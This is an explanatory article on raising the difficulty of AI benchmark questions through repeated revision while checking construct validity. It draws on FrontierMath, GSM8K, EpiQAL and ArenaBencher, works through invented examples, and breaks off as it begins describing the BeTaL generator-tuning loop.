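# Making benchmark questions harder by repeated revision, and checking that they still test the intended skill

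## What makes a test question hard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and governments use them to judge how capable models are. Scores on any one benchmark tend to climb until the best models get almost everything right. Its makers then often rewrite questions, add wrong options, swap easy questions for harder ones, or remove questions that current models can answer, and scores fall. But a question can become harder in ways unrelated to the skill it was supposed to test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the added difficulty is related to that skill.

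### Questions, keys and scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the stored one.

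Here is an invented problem of the same kind:

> A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls and packs the rolls in bags of 8. How many bags does it fill?

This text is the question stem. The answer key is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, here 21, since 14 × 12 = 168 and 168 ÷ 8 = 21. A multiple-choice version would also have answer options, such as 20, 21, 112 and 168. The three wrong options are distractors, and a good distractor matches a mistake that somebody might make. A solver who multiplies and stops will pick 168, and one who multiplies the trays by the size of the bag will pick 112. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40% use multiple choice at least in part, and 81% use exact matching at least in part.

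Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Under exact matching, a model gets no credit for a sound method with a mistake in the last line, but full credit for a lucky guess. On questions with four options, blind guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%.

### Saturation

People usually want harder questions because of saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how fast this can happen. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 because GSM8K and a harder collection called MATH no longer separated the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, and the best models at the time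 solved fewer than 2% of them.

After models improved, Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. QbitAI reports that the best score at launch was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which corresponds to three of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

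The FrontierMath problems stayed hard for fourteen months. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the company's new model.

The first and last scores in this series come from slightly different sets of questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the list of changes in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the corrected version, reported that all scores were higher and the rankings were similar. Some of the rise from 5% therefore comes from corrected questions, but not all of it, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 38% on the old set.

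Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved before. A better model could now outscore GPT-6 Astra by only one question. Tier 4 still separates weaker models from stronger ones, since the other four models with Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 87.8%. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more fully saturated, because all six models in the same table score between 92.6% and 96.0%.

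Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that mathematicians have not solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Benchmark results form a grid with a row for each question, a column for each model, and a 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) in each cell. The average of a column is that model's accuracy. The average of a row is the share of models that answered that question correctly, and the question's difficulty is the share that failed. If 90 of 100 models solve the bakery problem, its difficulty is 10%.

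Test theorists often express difficulty as a number that is larger for easier questions. For example, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which analyses models' results one question at a time, uses an "item difficulty index" equal to the average score on a question.

A question's measured difficulty depends on the test-takers as much as on the text. The paper computed difficulty for two groups of models. The first group, 66 models from before November 2023, took MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The second, 72 models from after June 2024, took MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU designed to be harder. The paper warns against comparing the two sets of values, because each is specific to its sample of models. Many of the MMLU-Pro questions were very easy for the newer group, although their wording hadn't changed since their makers chose them to be hard.

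A question's difficulty also depends on which tools the test-taker can use. In one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, contestants have to count the triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes this as easy with a short Python script and much harder without one. A computer can easily check all of the roughly 387 million triples, but a contestant working by hand needs some number theory to narrow the search. A model that can run code doesn't need that number theory, so the problem mostly tests whether it can write a loop.

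People and models can also find the same question hard for different reasons. Another competition problem in Epoch AI's article concerns a random line through a regular hexagon. The reference solution handles triangles first, then rectangles, and works up to the hexagon. xAI's model Grok 4 used coordinates and a quadruple integral, an approach that Epoch AI doubts a human contestant would have had time for. The hard part for a person is finding the shortcut, which a model doesn't need if it calculates quickly and reliably.

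Even a single model can answer different questions correctly from one run to the next. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs but did not solve all the same problems both times. Across the two runs, it solved eight different problems, or 17%.

### The skill behind the score

Psychologists call the skill or trait that a test is meant to measure its construct. Nobody can observe a construct such as reasoning ability or personality directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people or models do on some set of tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores support claims about the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea its modern form in 1955, when writing about psychological tests. For GSM8K, construct validity is the degree to which a high score supports the claim that a model is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning.

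The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to construct validity. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct.

A model's preference for a particular word can cause construct-irrelevant variance. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark consists of short deduction puzzles. For instance, the stem states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the model has to name what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped 1,000 of these puzzles by which models tended to get them right. The puzzles fell into three clusters that followed the correct answer. Nearly all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" were grouped together, as were all those with the answer "sheep". Part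 of the difference between models therefore seems to reflect which animal a model is inclined to name, perhaps because wolves are frightening in most of its training text. Formatting can have a similar effect. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which can itself be hard for models to produce.

An irrelevant factor, such as access to the answers, can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's access had helped its models, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. This suggests that the model had not learned the answers, though 20 problems are too few to settle much.

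Under-representation is harder to notice, because a test yields no wrong answers on material it leaves out. The AIME bars calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built only from such problems would not predict how well models handle larger numbers, which they struggle with. Tests of research mathematics have bigger gaps. In its article on Grok 4, Epoch AI lists abilities it had no way to measure, including making interesting conjectures and applying a technique from one field to another that looks unrelated.

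FrontierMath also leaves out the argument, since it rewards only the final answer. QbitAI reports that the first few Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. A correct answer to this sort of problem would be marked 1 in the grid whichever method produced it.

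### One word problem, four harder versions

Suppose an arithmetic reasoning benchmark contains 300 questions like the one about the bakery, and 90% of models solve each question, so the average score is 90%. The benchmark's makers want harder questions and try four revisions, each of which lowers the average to 60%.

| Version | Question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls and packs the rolls in bags of 8. How many bags does it fill? | 21 |
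| Added step | A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls. One third of the rolls burn, and the bakery throws them away. It packs the rest in bags of 8. How many bags does it fill? | 14 |
| Obscure wording | From fourteen salvers, each laden with a dozen manchets, a purveyor fills sachets by the octad. How many sachets ensue? | 21 |
| Wrong key | The original text | 20 |
| Too long | The original text, plus an instruction to list every roll by number, with its tray and its bag, before answering | 21 |

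With the added step, a solver has to find a third of 168, subtract it, and divide the remaining 112 by 8. A model that overlooks the burnt rolls will answer 21, and one that divides the number of burnt rolls by 8 instead of the number of good ones will answer 7. Both answers come from mistakes in arithmetic reasoning, which the benchmark is meant to detect.

The obscure version needs the same sums as the original, but a model fails it because of words like "manchet" (a kind of bread) and "octad" (a group of eight). This difficulty is construct-irrelevant on a test of arithmetic. On a test of rare English words, however, the vocabulary would be a fair way to make the question harder, while an extra sum would add irrelevant difficulty.

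The wrong key lowers the score on a single question by far more than thirty points. Ninety models in a hundred still answer 21, and all ninety now lose the mark. If no model happens to give the wrong number, the makers need wrong keys on only 100 of the 300 questions to bring the average down to 60%, because 90% of the remaining 200 is 180, and 180 out of 300 is 60%. A perfect model would score 67%. Wrong keys also hurt the strong models most, since a model that would have failed the question anyway has no mark to lose. They therefore spoil a question's discrimination, its power to separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

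The last version also leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The difficulty comes from a limit on output, which developers count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If each line of the list takes about ten tokens, 168 rolls need nearly 1,700. Under a limit of 1,000, a model that abbreviates will reach the answer, but one that writes out full lines will run out of tokens first. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens for FrontierMath because they were increasingly exceeding the old limit, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI scores a missing answer as zero, the same as a wrong one.

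All four revisions give an average score of 60%, but only the added step makes the questions test more arithmetic reasoning. The models' answers are more useful than the average for identifying that revision. Models that fail the added step make recognisable mistakes, such as answering 21 or 7. With the wrong key, most of the answers marked wrong are the same correct number, and with the output limit, the failed answers are blank.

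Even the added step can cause problems if the makers reuse it too often. Once they find that burning a third of the rolls lowers scores, they might add a similar loss to all 300 questions. Each question would be a fair test of arithmetic reasoning, but the set would mostly test whether a model can subtract a fraction from a total. A model that is very bad at rates or percentages could then score very well.

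## Stating the skill before changing the questions

The same change can be fair on one test and unfair on another, so a benchmark's makers need to decide what they are testing before they rewrite any questions. They also need to write it down, because once scores start falling, it is tempting to count every drop as a success. A useful specification names the skill and lists the demands that a rewritten question may and may not add. A demand is anything a solver needs to answer the question, such as a fact, a step of reasoning or the ability to keep track of a long text.

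Designers of school tests have a procedure for specifying what a test measures, which *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts to language model benchmarks. Benchmark makers first state which models will take the test, who will read the scores, and what those readers will do with them. They then decide which capabilities to measure, which questions could give evidence of those capabilities, how to present the questions to a model, which questions to include in the final test, and how to turn answers into scores. They must describe and justify each choice, and support the justification with evidence, for instance from experts who check that the questions require the skill. Liu and colleagues examined the well-known benchmarks BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM this way and found that their makers had left many choices unjustified and untested.

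In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 suggests a quick check on any specification, which is to imagine training a model on similar questions until it scores 90% and then ask what it still couldn't do. If the questions are all about burnt rolls in a bakery, the skills it lacked would include working with rates and percentages.

### How often makers define the skill

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks indicates roughly how common such specifications are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded papers that didn't introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. Its decisions differed from a person's on three of 50 test papers. Finally,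 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

The reviewers judged that 78.2% of the papers defined the skill they measured. Roughly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers understand differently. (The review's text gives 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix, 225 contested and 203 agreed, give 53%.) Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

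The 78.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. A second expert independently coded each of 46 of the papers, and the two experts agreed on whether a paper defined its skill only 53.7% of the time. If each had said "yes" to a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed on about 66%. The experts apparently had different ideas of what counts as a definition. They agreed much more often on factual matters, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available (95%).

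The review makes eight recommendations: define the skill, measure only that skill, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the questions in training, compare models statistically, analyse their errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Anyone who revises an older benchmark should also explain how each change improves validity and report scores on the old and new versions together.

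Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Its makers attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so the review recommends rating how much of each a problem needs. The problems also require calculation, so a model that reasons well could still lose marks for an arithmetic mistake. To avoid this, the review suggests letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. For the bakery problem, a model would then write 14 × 12 ÷ 8 and would not need to calculate the result, 21.

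### Common changes and their side effects

Most ways of raising difficulty can add a demand that the makers want along with one that they don't.

| Change | Intended demand | Unintended demand or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a thing instead of naming it | Working out what the description refers to | Rare words or outside knowledge; a description that fits two things |
| More reasoning steps | Planning, and combining intermediate results | Avoiding slips in many repetitions of an easy step |
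| More answer options | Telling the answer apart from more near misses | Choosing between two defensible options; fewer lucky guesses |
| Longer input | Connecting facts that are far apart | Coping with sheer length, even when the facts are easy to connect |
| Irrelevant material | Recognising which facts matter | Guessing what the writer considered irrelevant |
| Unfamiliar rules | Reasoning from the rules given | Deciphering badly explained rules |
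| Removing easy questions | More of the difficult parts of the skill | Whatever else the remaining questions share, such as a topic or wrong keys |

When models match words in the question to words in the answer, question writers can replace names with descriptions. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *EpiQAL* for questions about disease research. The change is fair if the specification includes identifying things from descriptions.

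Adding steps to a question can make it harder without requiring more of the intended skill, because small error rates compound. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting ten simple additions in one question and requiring all ten answers to be correct. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, even though the sums need no more quantitative reasoning than before.

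Length is also a poor measure of reasoning. *R-Bench* (2025), a set of graduate-level questions, used experts to remove questions that mainly tested knowledge. To make sure that the rest tested reasoning, it then dropped every question that took fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning. But a model can spend 2,000 tokens on a tedious list, and a difficult question may have a short solution. Longer inputs can also make a benchmark harder without changing its questions. In *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025), models from early 2025 became less accurate on the same 129 questions as the surrounding text grew.

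More answer options lower scores even if the new distractors are useless. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It will average 70% with four options and 64% with ten, though its ability hasn't changed.

Unfamiliar rules make memorised answers less useful. If scores fall after the rules change, the original scores may have depended partly on memory. That would be a reason to keep the new rules, provided a careful reader can follow them.

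### Removing easy questions

Removing questions that models answer correctly can change what a benchmark tests, even though the wording of the remaining questions stays the same. An easy question may be the only one that tests some part of the skill. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this kind of filtering can eliminate all coverage of an ability that the task needs, just because the model used as a filter already has it. For example, a reading test might lose every question about negation, and a later model could then misread "not" without losing marks.

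Filtering out easy questions can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. Model A answers 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, while model B answers 80% and 45%. A leads by 67.5% to 62.5% on the full set, but B leads by 45% to 40% once the easy questions are removed. Which result is more useful depends on the mix of questions that the specification requires.

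In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate each question's difficulty from models' answers, place the questions on a line from 0 to 1, and look for the widest stretch with no questions in it. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than this gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement completely, however many times researchers run it. For instance, if benchmark makers remove every question below 0.4, they can no longer see any change in that range.

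Sun and colleagues studied 25 benchmarks and found that ten had a markedly uneven spread of questions. Spacing those questions evenly would require moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range. An even spread is only a default for makers with no reason to prefer another mix. Where gaps matter, adding a few well-placed questions helps. Sun and colleagues rewrote existing questions to fill the gaps, and adding three per benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%.

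Benchmark makers can also filter out easy questions without losing whole categories. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had too many questions about science and technology, and 32.8% of its answers were dates. While correcting these imbalances, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) kept the hardest questions within each topic and answer type, which reduced the set from 1,855 questions to 1,218. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can describe data that changes over time, released a hard subset of 7,000 questions along with the full set of 38,400.

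The case for removing a question is much stronger when it doesn't need the skill at all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering questions for a model that searches the web by dropping those that a model could answer without searching. shash42 reports that models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the image. Answering those questions correctly is weak evidence that a model can interpret images, however hard the questions are.

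### A sample specification

Take this invented question about a medical study:

> Researchers randomly assigned 400 adults with high blood pressure to take a drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell by an average of 12 mmHg in the drug group and 9 mmHg in the placebo group. By how much did the drug itself lower blood pressure, on average?
>
> (a) 3 mmHg (b) 9 mmHg (c) 12 mmHg (d) 21 mmHg

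The key is (a), because the placebo group shows how far blood pressure would have fallen without the drug. A model that copies the most prominent number will choose (c). The specification might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Comparing language models on short summaries of medical trials |
| Skill | Working out what a trial's results support by combining findings in the passage |
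| Assumed knowledge | Everyday English, the meaning of "placebo", addition and subtraction |
| Demands a rewrite may add | Up to four findings to combine; comparisons between groups; distractors that match a mistake in reading the results |
| Demands a rewrite may not add | Other medical knowledge; rare words; harder arithmetic; passages over 300 words |
| Answer key | The passage supports one option and rules out the others |
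| Coverage | At least a quarter of the questions combine only two findings, however well models do on them |
| Scoring | One mark for the right letter, with a second try if the model gives no letter |

The specification rules out a proposed rewrite that replaces "blood pressure" in the question with "the quantity that a sphygmomanometer records". Some models might fail because they don't know the word "sphygmomanometer", but the trial's results are no harder to interpret.

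Another rewrite splits the results by age. Half of each group is under 65, and in these people blood pressure falls by 15 mmHg with the drug and 10 with the placebo. In older people it falls by 9 with the drug and 8 with the placebo. The new question asks how much more the drug itself lowered blood pressure in the younger people than in the older ones. A solver has to subtract the placebo result from the drug result in each age group, which gives 5 and 1. The difference between these, 4 mmHg, is the correct answer. Anyone who forgets the placebo will answer 6. The makers can accept this rewrite because it combines four findings using only subtraction.

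The last proposal keeps the question unchanged but puts the passage in the middle of the full 9,000-word trial report. This breaks the 300-word limit, so the makers have to reject it. A doctor might reasonably object to that, since real trial reports are long.

### Skills that include length and distraction

The doctor's objection applies to most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of papers describe the skill they measure as a combination of several abilities. Someone who reasons well about three tidy sentences but loses track of the argument in a real document would read medical research poorly. On this view, handling length and distraction is part of reasoning, and a test without them is too narrow. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, deliberately includes both.

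The objection is a good reason to change the specification, but not to mix everything into one score. The makers can list length as a second demand and ask the same questions with the short passage and with the full report. Suppose one model scores 80% on the short passages and 40% on the reports, while another scores 60% on both. Their averages are equal, but the first model's main weakness is finding the relevant passage, and the second's is interpreting results. Separate measurement is already common. In the review's appendix, experts recorded that 261 papers measured the parts of a skill separately and 46 did not.

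Zhou and colleagues wrote scales for rating questions in existing benchmarks on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the time a competent person would need. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with a consensus of five people. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other ability.

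These ratings let researchers describe a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% on a set of questions that mainly demanded knowledge of natural sciences, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3.

It is harder to separate the demands afterwards using only overall scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines statistical methods for estimating a few underlying abilities from models' scores on many benchmarks. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" these methods find is often a proxy for model size. Kearns got better results with a method that takes size into account, but it still needs scores from many models. Benchmark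 makers who write a short and a long version of each question can measure how much length lowers scores by testing a single model.

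## Rewriting questions in rounds with models as the gauge

A specification tells benchmark makers which rewrites they may accept, but not which ones models will find harder. To learn that, they have to test models on each new version. They usually work in a loop:

1. Give the question to one or more reference models, the models whose failures decide which questions the makers keep or rewrite.
2. If the reference models do too well, rewrite the question.
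3. Give them the new version.
4. Stop once they do badly enough, or after a fixed number of rewrites.

Steps 2 and 3 make up a refinement round. Language models can also do the rewriting, which makes the loop much cheaper than paying experts for new questions. The loop's weak point is step 4, because a reference model can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

### Replacing names with descriptions

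EpiQAL, the benchmark of questions about disease research, is a well-documented example. Wei and colleagues had a language model write questions about 500 articles from a journal on neglected tropical diseases, in three subsets of just under 480 questions each. Questions in subset A ask for facts stated in the article, while those in subset B require inferences that combine several findings. For subset C, they removed the article's discussion section, and the questions ask which conclusion the remaining evidence supports.

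Only subsets B and C went through the loop. Each of their questions has one right option, but the instructions leave open how many options are right, so a model can tick more than one. The makers score each model's answer like this:

difficulty score = 1 − (0.3 × F1 + 0.7 × exact match)

Exact match is 1 if the model ticks only the right option, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit and is twice the number of right options ticked, divided by the total number ticked plus the number in the answer key. The difficulty score is 0 when the model ticks only the right option and 1 when it misses that option. If the model ticks the right option and one distractor, exact match is 0 and F1 is 2/3, so the difficulty score is 0.8.

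The makers average this score over four reference models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. They rewrite a question if the average is below 0.2. One model's error is enough to reach that threshold. If three models are right and the fourth is completely wrong, the average is 0.25, and the question counts as hard enough. It also passes if the fourth model selects the right option along with one distractor, because the average is then exactly 0.2.

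Wei and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 because they saw a natural boundary there. Raising it to 0.25 would have increased the share of easy questions in subset B from 33.7% to 61.9%. The jump falls there because of the formula. With four models and one right option, an average between 0.2 and just under 0.25 is possible only if exactly one model fails, by ticking the right option along with at least one distractor. So 28% of the questions lie between the two thresholds because a single model ticked too many options. The most likely one is Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, which often does this. It ticked exactly the right option on only 25% of the finished subset B, so its failures alone could certify about three quarters of the questions.

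To rewrite a question, a model picks out a central name in the stem and searches the web for it. A model then condenses six of the results into a description, which replaces the name. The options stay the same. If the question is still too easy after three rounds, the benchmark keeps the third version anyway. Here is one of EpiQAL's examples, heavily shortened:

| Version | Question stem |
|---|---|
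| Original | What is the main implication of involving patients early in developing medicines for neglected tropical diseases, according to a study of cutaneous leishmaniasis? |
| Round 1 | ... for neglected tropical diseases, according to a study of a skin disorder that sandflies spread and *Leishmania* parasites cause? |
| Round 2 | ... for neglected tropical diseases, according to a study of a skin disorder that sandflies spread and single-celled parasites of over 20 species cause? |
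| Round 3 | ... for a varied group of infections that mainly affect poor people in hot countries, according to a study of a skin disorder that sandflies spread and single-celled parasites of over 20 species cause? |

The rewriting lengthens the full stem from 38 words to 100 and leaves fewer names that a model could match with the options. But the model is given the article, which reports one study of one disease, so it can find the answer without working out which disease the stem describes. The rewriting therefore mostly adds more text to read.

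The rewriting also comes after EpiQAL's main quality check. In that check, three models vote three times each on whether every option has the right label, and a person reviews any option with exactly five of the nine votes in its favour. The published algorithm doesn't repeat this check on the new stems. Three doctoral students did, though, rate a sample of 80 finished questions from B and C on a scale from 1 to 3. Correctness averaged 2.81 in B and 2.92 in C, and clarity averaged 2.65 in B and 2.51 in C.

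### How much harder the questions became

In subset B, 161 of the 478 questions were too easy at first and went through the loop. Of these, 28 reached the threshold after one round, 12 after two and 9 after three. The other 112, almost a quarter of the subset, never reached it, yet they kept their longest stems.

In a controlled test, Wei and colleagues also rewrote every question in subset C three times, whether or not it was easy. The table shows the share of exact matches for each version.

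| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.446 | 0.613 |
| Round 1 | 0.599 | 0.701 | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.593 |
| Round 2 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.635 | 0.415 | 0.586 |
| Round 3 | 0.601 | 0.704 | 0.630 | 0.425 | 0.590 |

The average fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, or about 13 questions per model. With 479 questions, the 95% margin of error on one model's score is about 4.5 points either way, which is larger than the fall. Comparing each question with its own rewrite is more precise, because the mix of topics stays the same. Qwen3-32B answered 27 fewer questions correctly after the rewrites. If its answers changed on 15% of the questions, or 72, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 8, so its fall is probably real. GPT-5-mini answered three more correctly, which is practically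 no change.

The average score then rose slightly in the third round. Wei and colleagues suggest that the descriptions had become so detailed that they gave models useful background knowledge. This could happen, but the rise is only about two questions per model, or 0.4 points, and Qwen3-32B's score kept falling. Across three runs of the finished subset C, the scores of GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-mini had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the rise may be random variation.

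Another of their experiments gives the explanation little support. They asked 13 models the questions without the article, first with the original stems and then with the finished ones. If the descriptions supplied useful knowledge, the models should have done better with the finished stems, but their average scores differed by less than one point in both subsets. This isn't a strong test, since about two thirds of the finished stems were unchanged. The descriptions might also help only when a model has the article, by pointing it to the right passage.

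### Stopping at the first failure

A revision loop can lower scores a lot and still produce bad questions, because it keeps any change that makes the reference model fail. Two invented examples show how.

> **Illustration 1: broken questions.** A benchmark maker rewrites each of 1,000 easy questions up to three times, stopping when the reference model first fails it. Each rewrite has an 8% chance of making the question too hard for the model while keeping it fair, and a 4% chance of breaking it, for instance by dropping a fact that the solver needs. The model always fails broken questions. It fails 319 questions in total, of which 106, a third, are broken. The maker then repeats the process with a stronger model, which reduces the 8% chance to 2%. This model fails 169 questions, of which 113, two thirds, are broken.

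When benchmark makers switch to a stronger reference model, it fails far fewer of the sound questions, while the number of broken questions hardly changes. A larger share of its failures therefore comes from mistakes in the questions, so the makers need to check those failures more carefully.

One remedy is to check each question and its answer for errors before counting any model's failure on it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models each write and answer a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models then look for a specific mistake in the answer, or for a flaw in the question such as two incompatible readings. Other models judge these objections, and people decide when the judges disagree, which took about 90 hours of work. If an objection is upheld, the question is dropped and no model loses a mark for failing it.

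Mistakes can still get through if no critic notices them. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other. Most contradictions involved weak models. Among pairs from the strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%.

The second problem arises even if every question is sound.

> **Illustration 2: lucky failures.** A model solves a question 80% of the time. The maker tests the model on the unchanged question up to three times, stopping at the first failure. The chance of three successes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the model fails at least once about 49% of the time. With 1,000 questions like this, the recorded score would drop to about 51%, but the model would score about 80% on a fresh run.

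If one model's failure is enough to stop the loop, using several reference models makes it more likely to stop on a chance failure. Four models that each solve a question 95% of the time, independently, have a 46% chance of at least one failure in three rounds. Makers should therefore discard the results that stopped the loop and test the models again on the final questions.

EpiQAL's figures suggest that some of its successes were of this kind. In subset C, 47 of the 148 questions that went through the loop reached the threshold. But in the experiment that rewrote every question three times, the number of easy questions fell only from 148 to about 141. Either many of the 47 became easy again in later rounds, or a similar number of harder questions became easy. The loop can't detect either change, because it leaves a question alone once it passes.

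### Choosing the hardest of several rewrites

Instead of rewriting one question until models fail it, makers can write several versions and keep the hardest. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, do this for GSM8K, for the CommonsenseQA test of everyday reasoning, and for a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. Their system takes one question at a time and works as follows:

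1. GPT-4o describes what the question tests. For a GSM8K problem, this includes the operations, the main concept and the real-world setting.
2. GPT-4o writes five new questions that test the same thing, with answers.
3. GPT-4o checks the new questions and answers, and the system discards any that it judges invalid.
4. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, try the rest. The system measures each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the stored answer a lower probability, and averages it over the three.
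5. The three questions with the highest loss become examples in the prompt for the next round.

After three rounds, the question with the highest loss replaces the original. Step 2 prompts for questions of similar difficulty, so most of the increase in difficulty must come from the selection in steps 4 and 5. This selection also favours questions with wrong answers that got past the check in step 3, because a capable model will give a wrong answer a low probability, which makes the question look hard.

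Average accuracy across the six models dropped from 71% to 38% on GSM8K and from 56% to 33% on CommonsenseQA. When a single model supplied the feedback in step 4, GSM8K accuracy fell only to 47%. Some of the drop may come from the rewritten questions being new, since the models may have seen the original GSM8K in training. Adding a randomly chosen rewrite to the comparison would have shown how much.

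Three people with mathematical expertise checked 100 of the new GSM8K questions. They judged that 95 still tested the original skill and that 96 were solvable and had the right answer. In one failure, the original problem used multiplication and subtraction to compare distances. The rewrite also needed division, and it did not state a time, which a solver would need to compare speed with distance.

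A 4% error rate is low for the benchmark as a whole, but faulty questions can make up a larger share of a model's failures. The best of the six models got 41% of the new questions wrong. If 4% of all questions are faulty and this model failed every one of them, they account for about a tenth of its failures. If a model could solve every sound question, all of its failures would be on faulty ones.

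Liu, Dineen and colleagues describe the new benchmarks as both fairer and better at separating models, but no revision can improve both by their measures. They measure separation by how far the models' accuracies lie from their average, and fairness by how close the models' numbers of failures lie to their average. Every question that a model doesn't get right counts as a failure, so the two measures always add up to 100%. The new questions are harder, but they separate the six models less. On GSM8K, separation fell from 15.2% to 12.2% as fairness rose from 84.8% to 87.8%. Separation also fell on the other two benchmarks with three models giving feedback.

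### Adjusting a problem generator

For some skills, a program can generate the questions and work out the answers, which removes most of the risk of wrong answer keys. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop called BeTaL to adjust the settings of such a program. The benchmark's makers choose a target accuracy, and the loop searches for settings that bring a chosen model's score close to that target rather than as low as possible.

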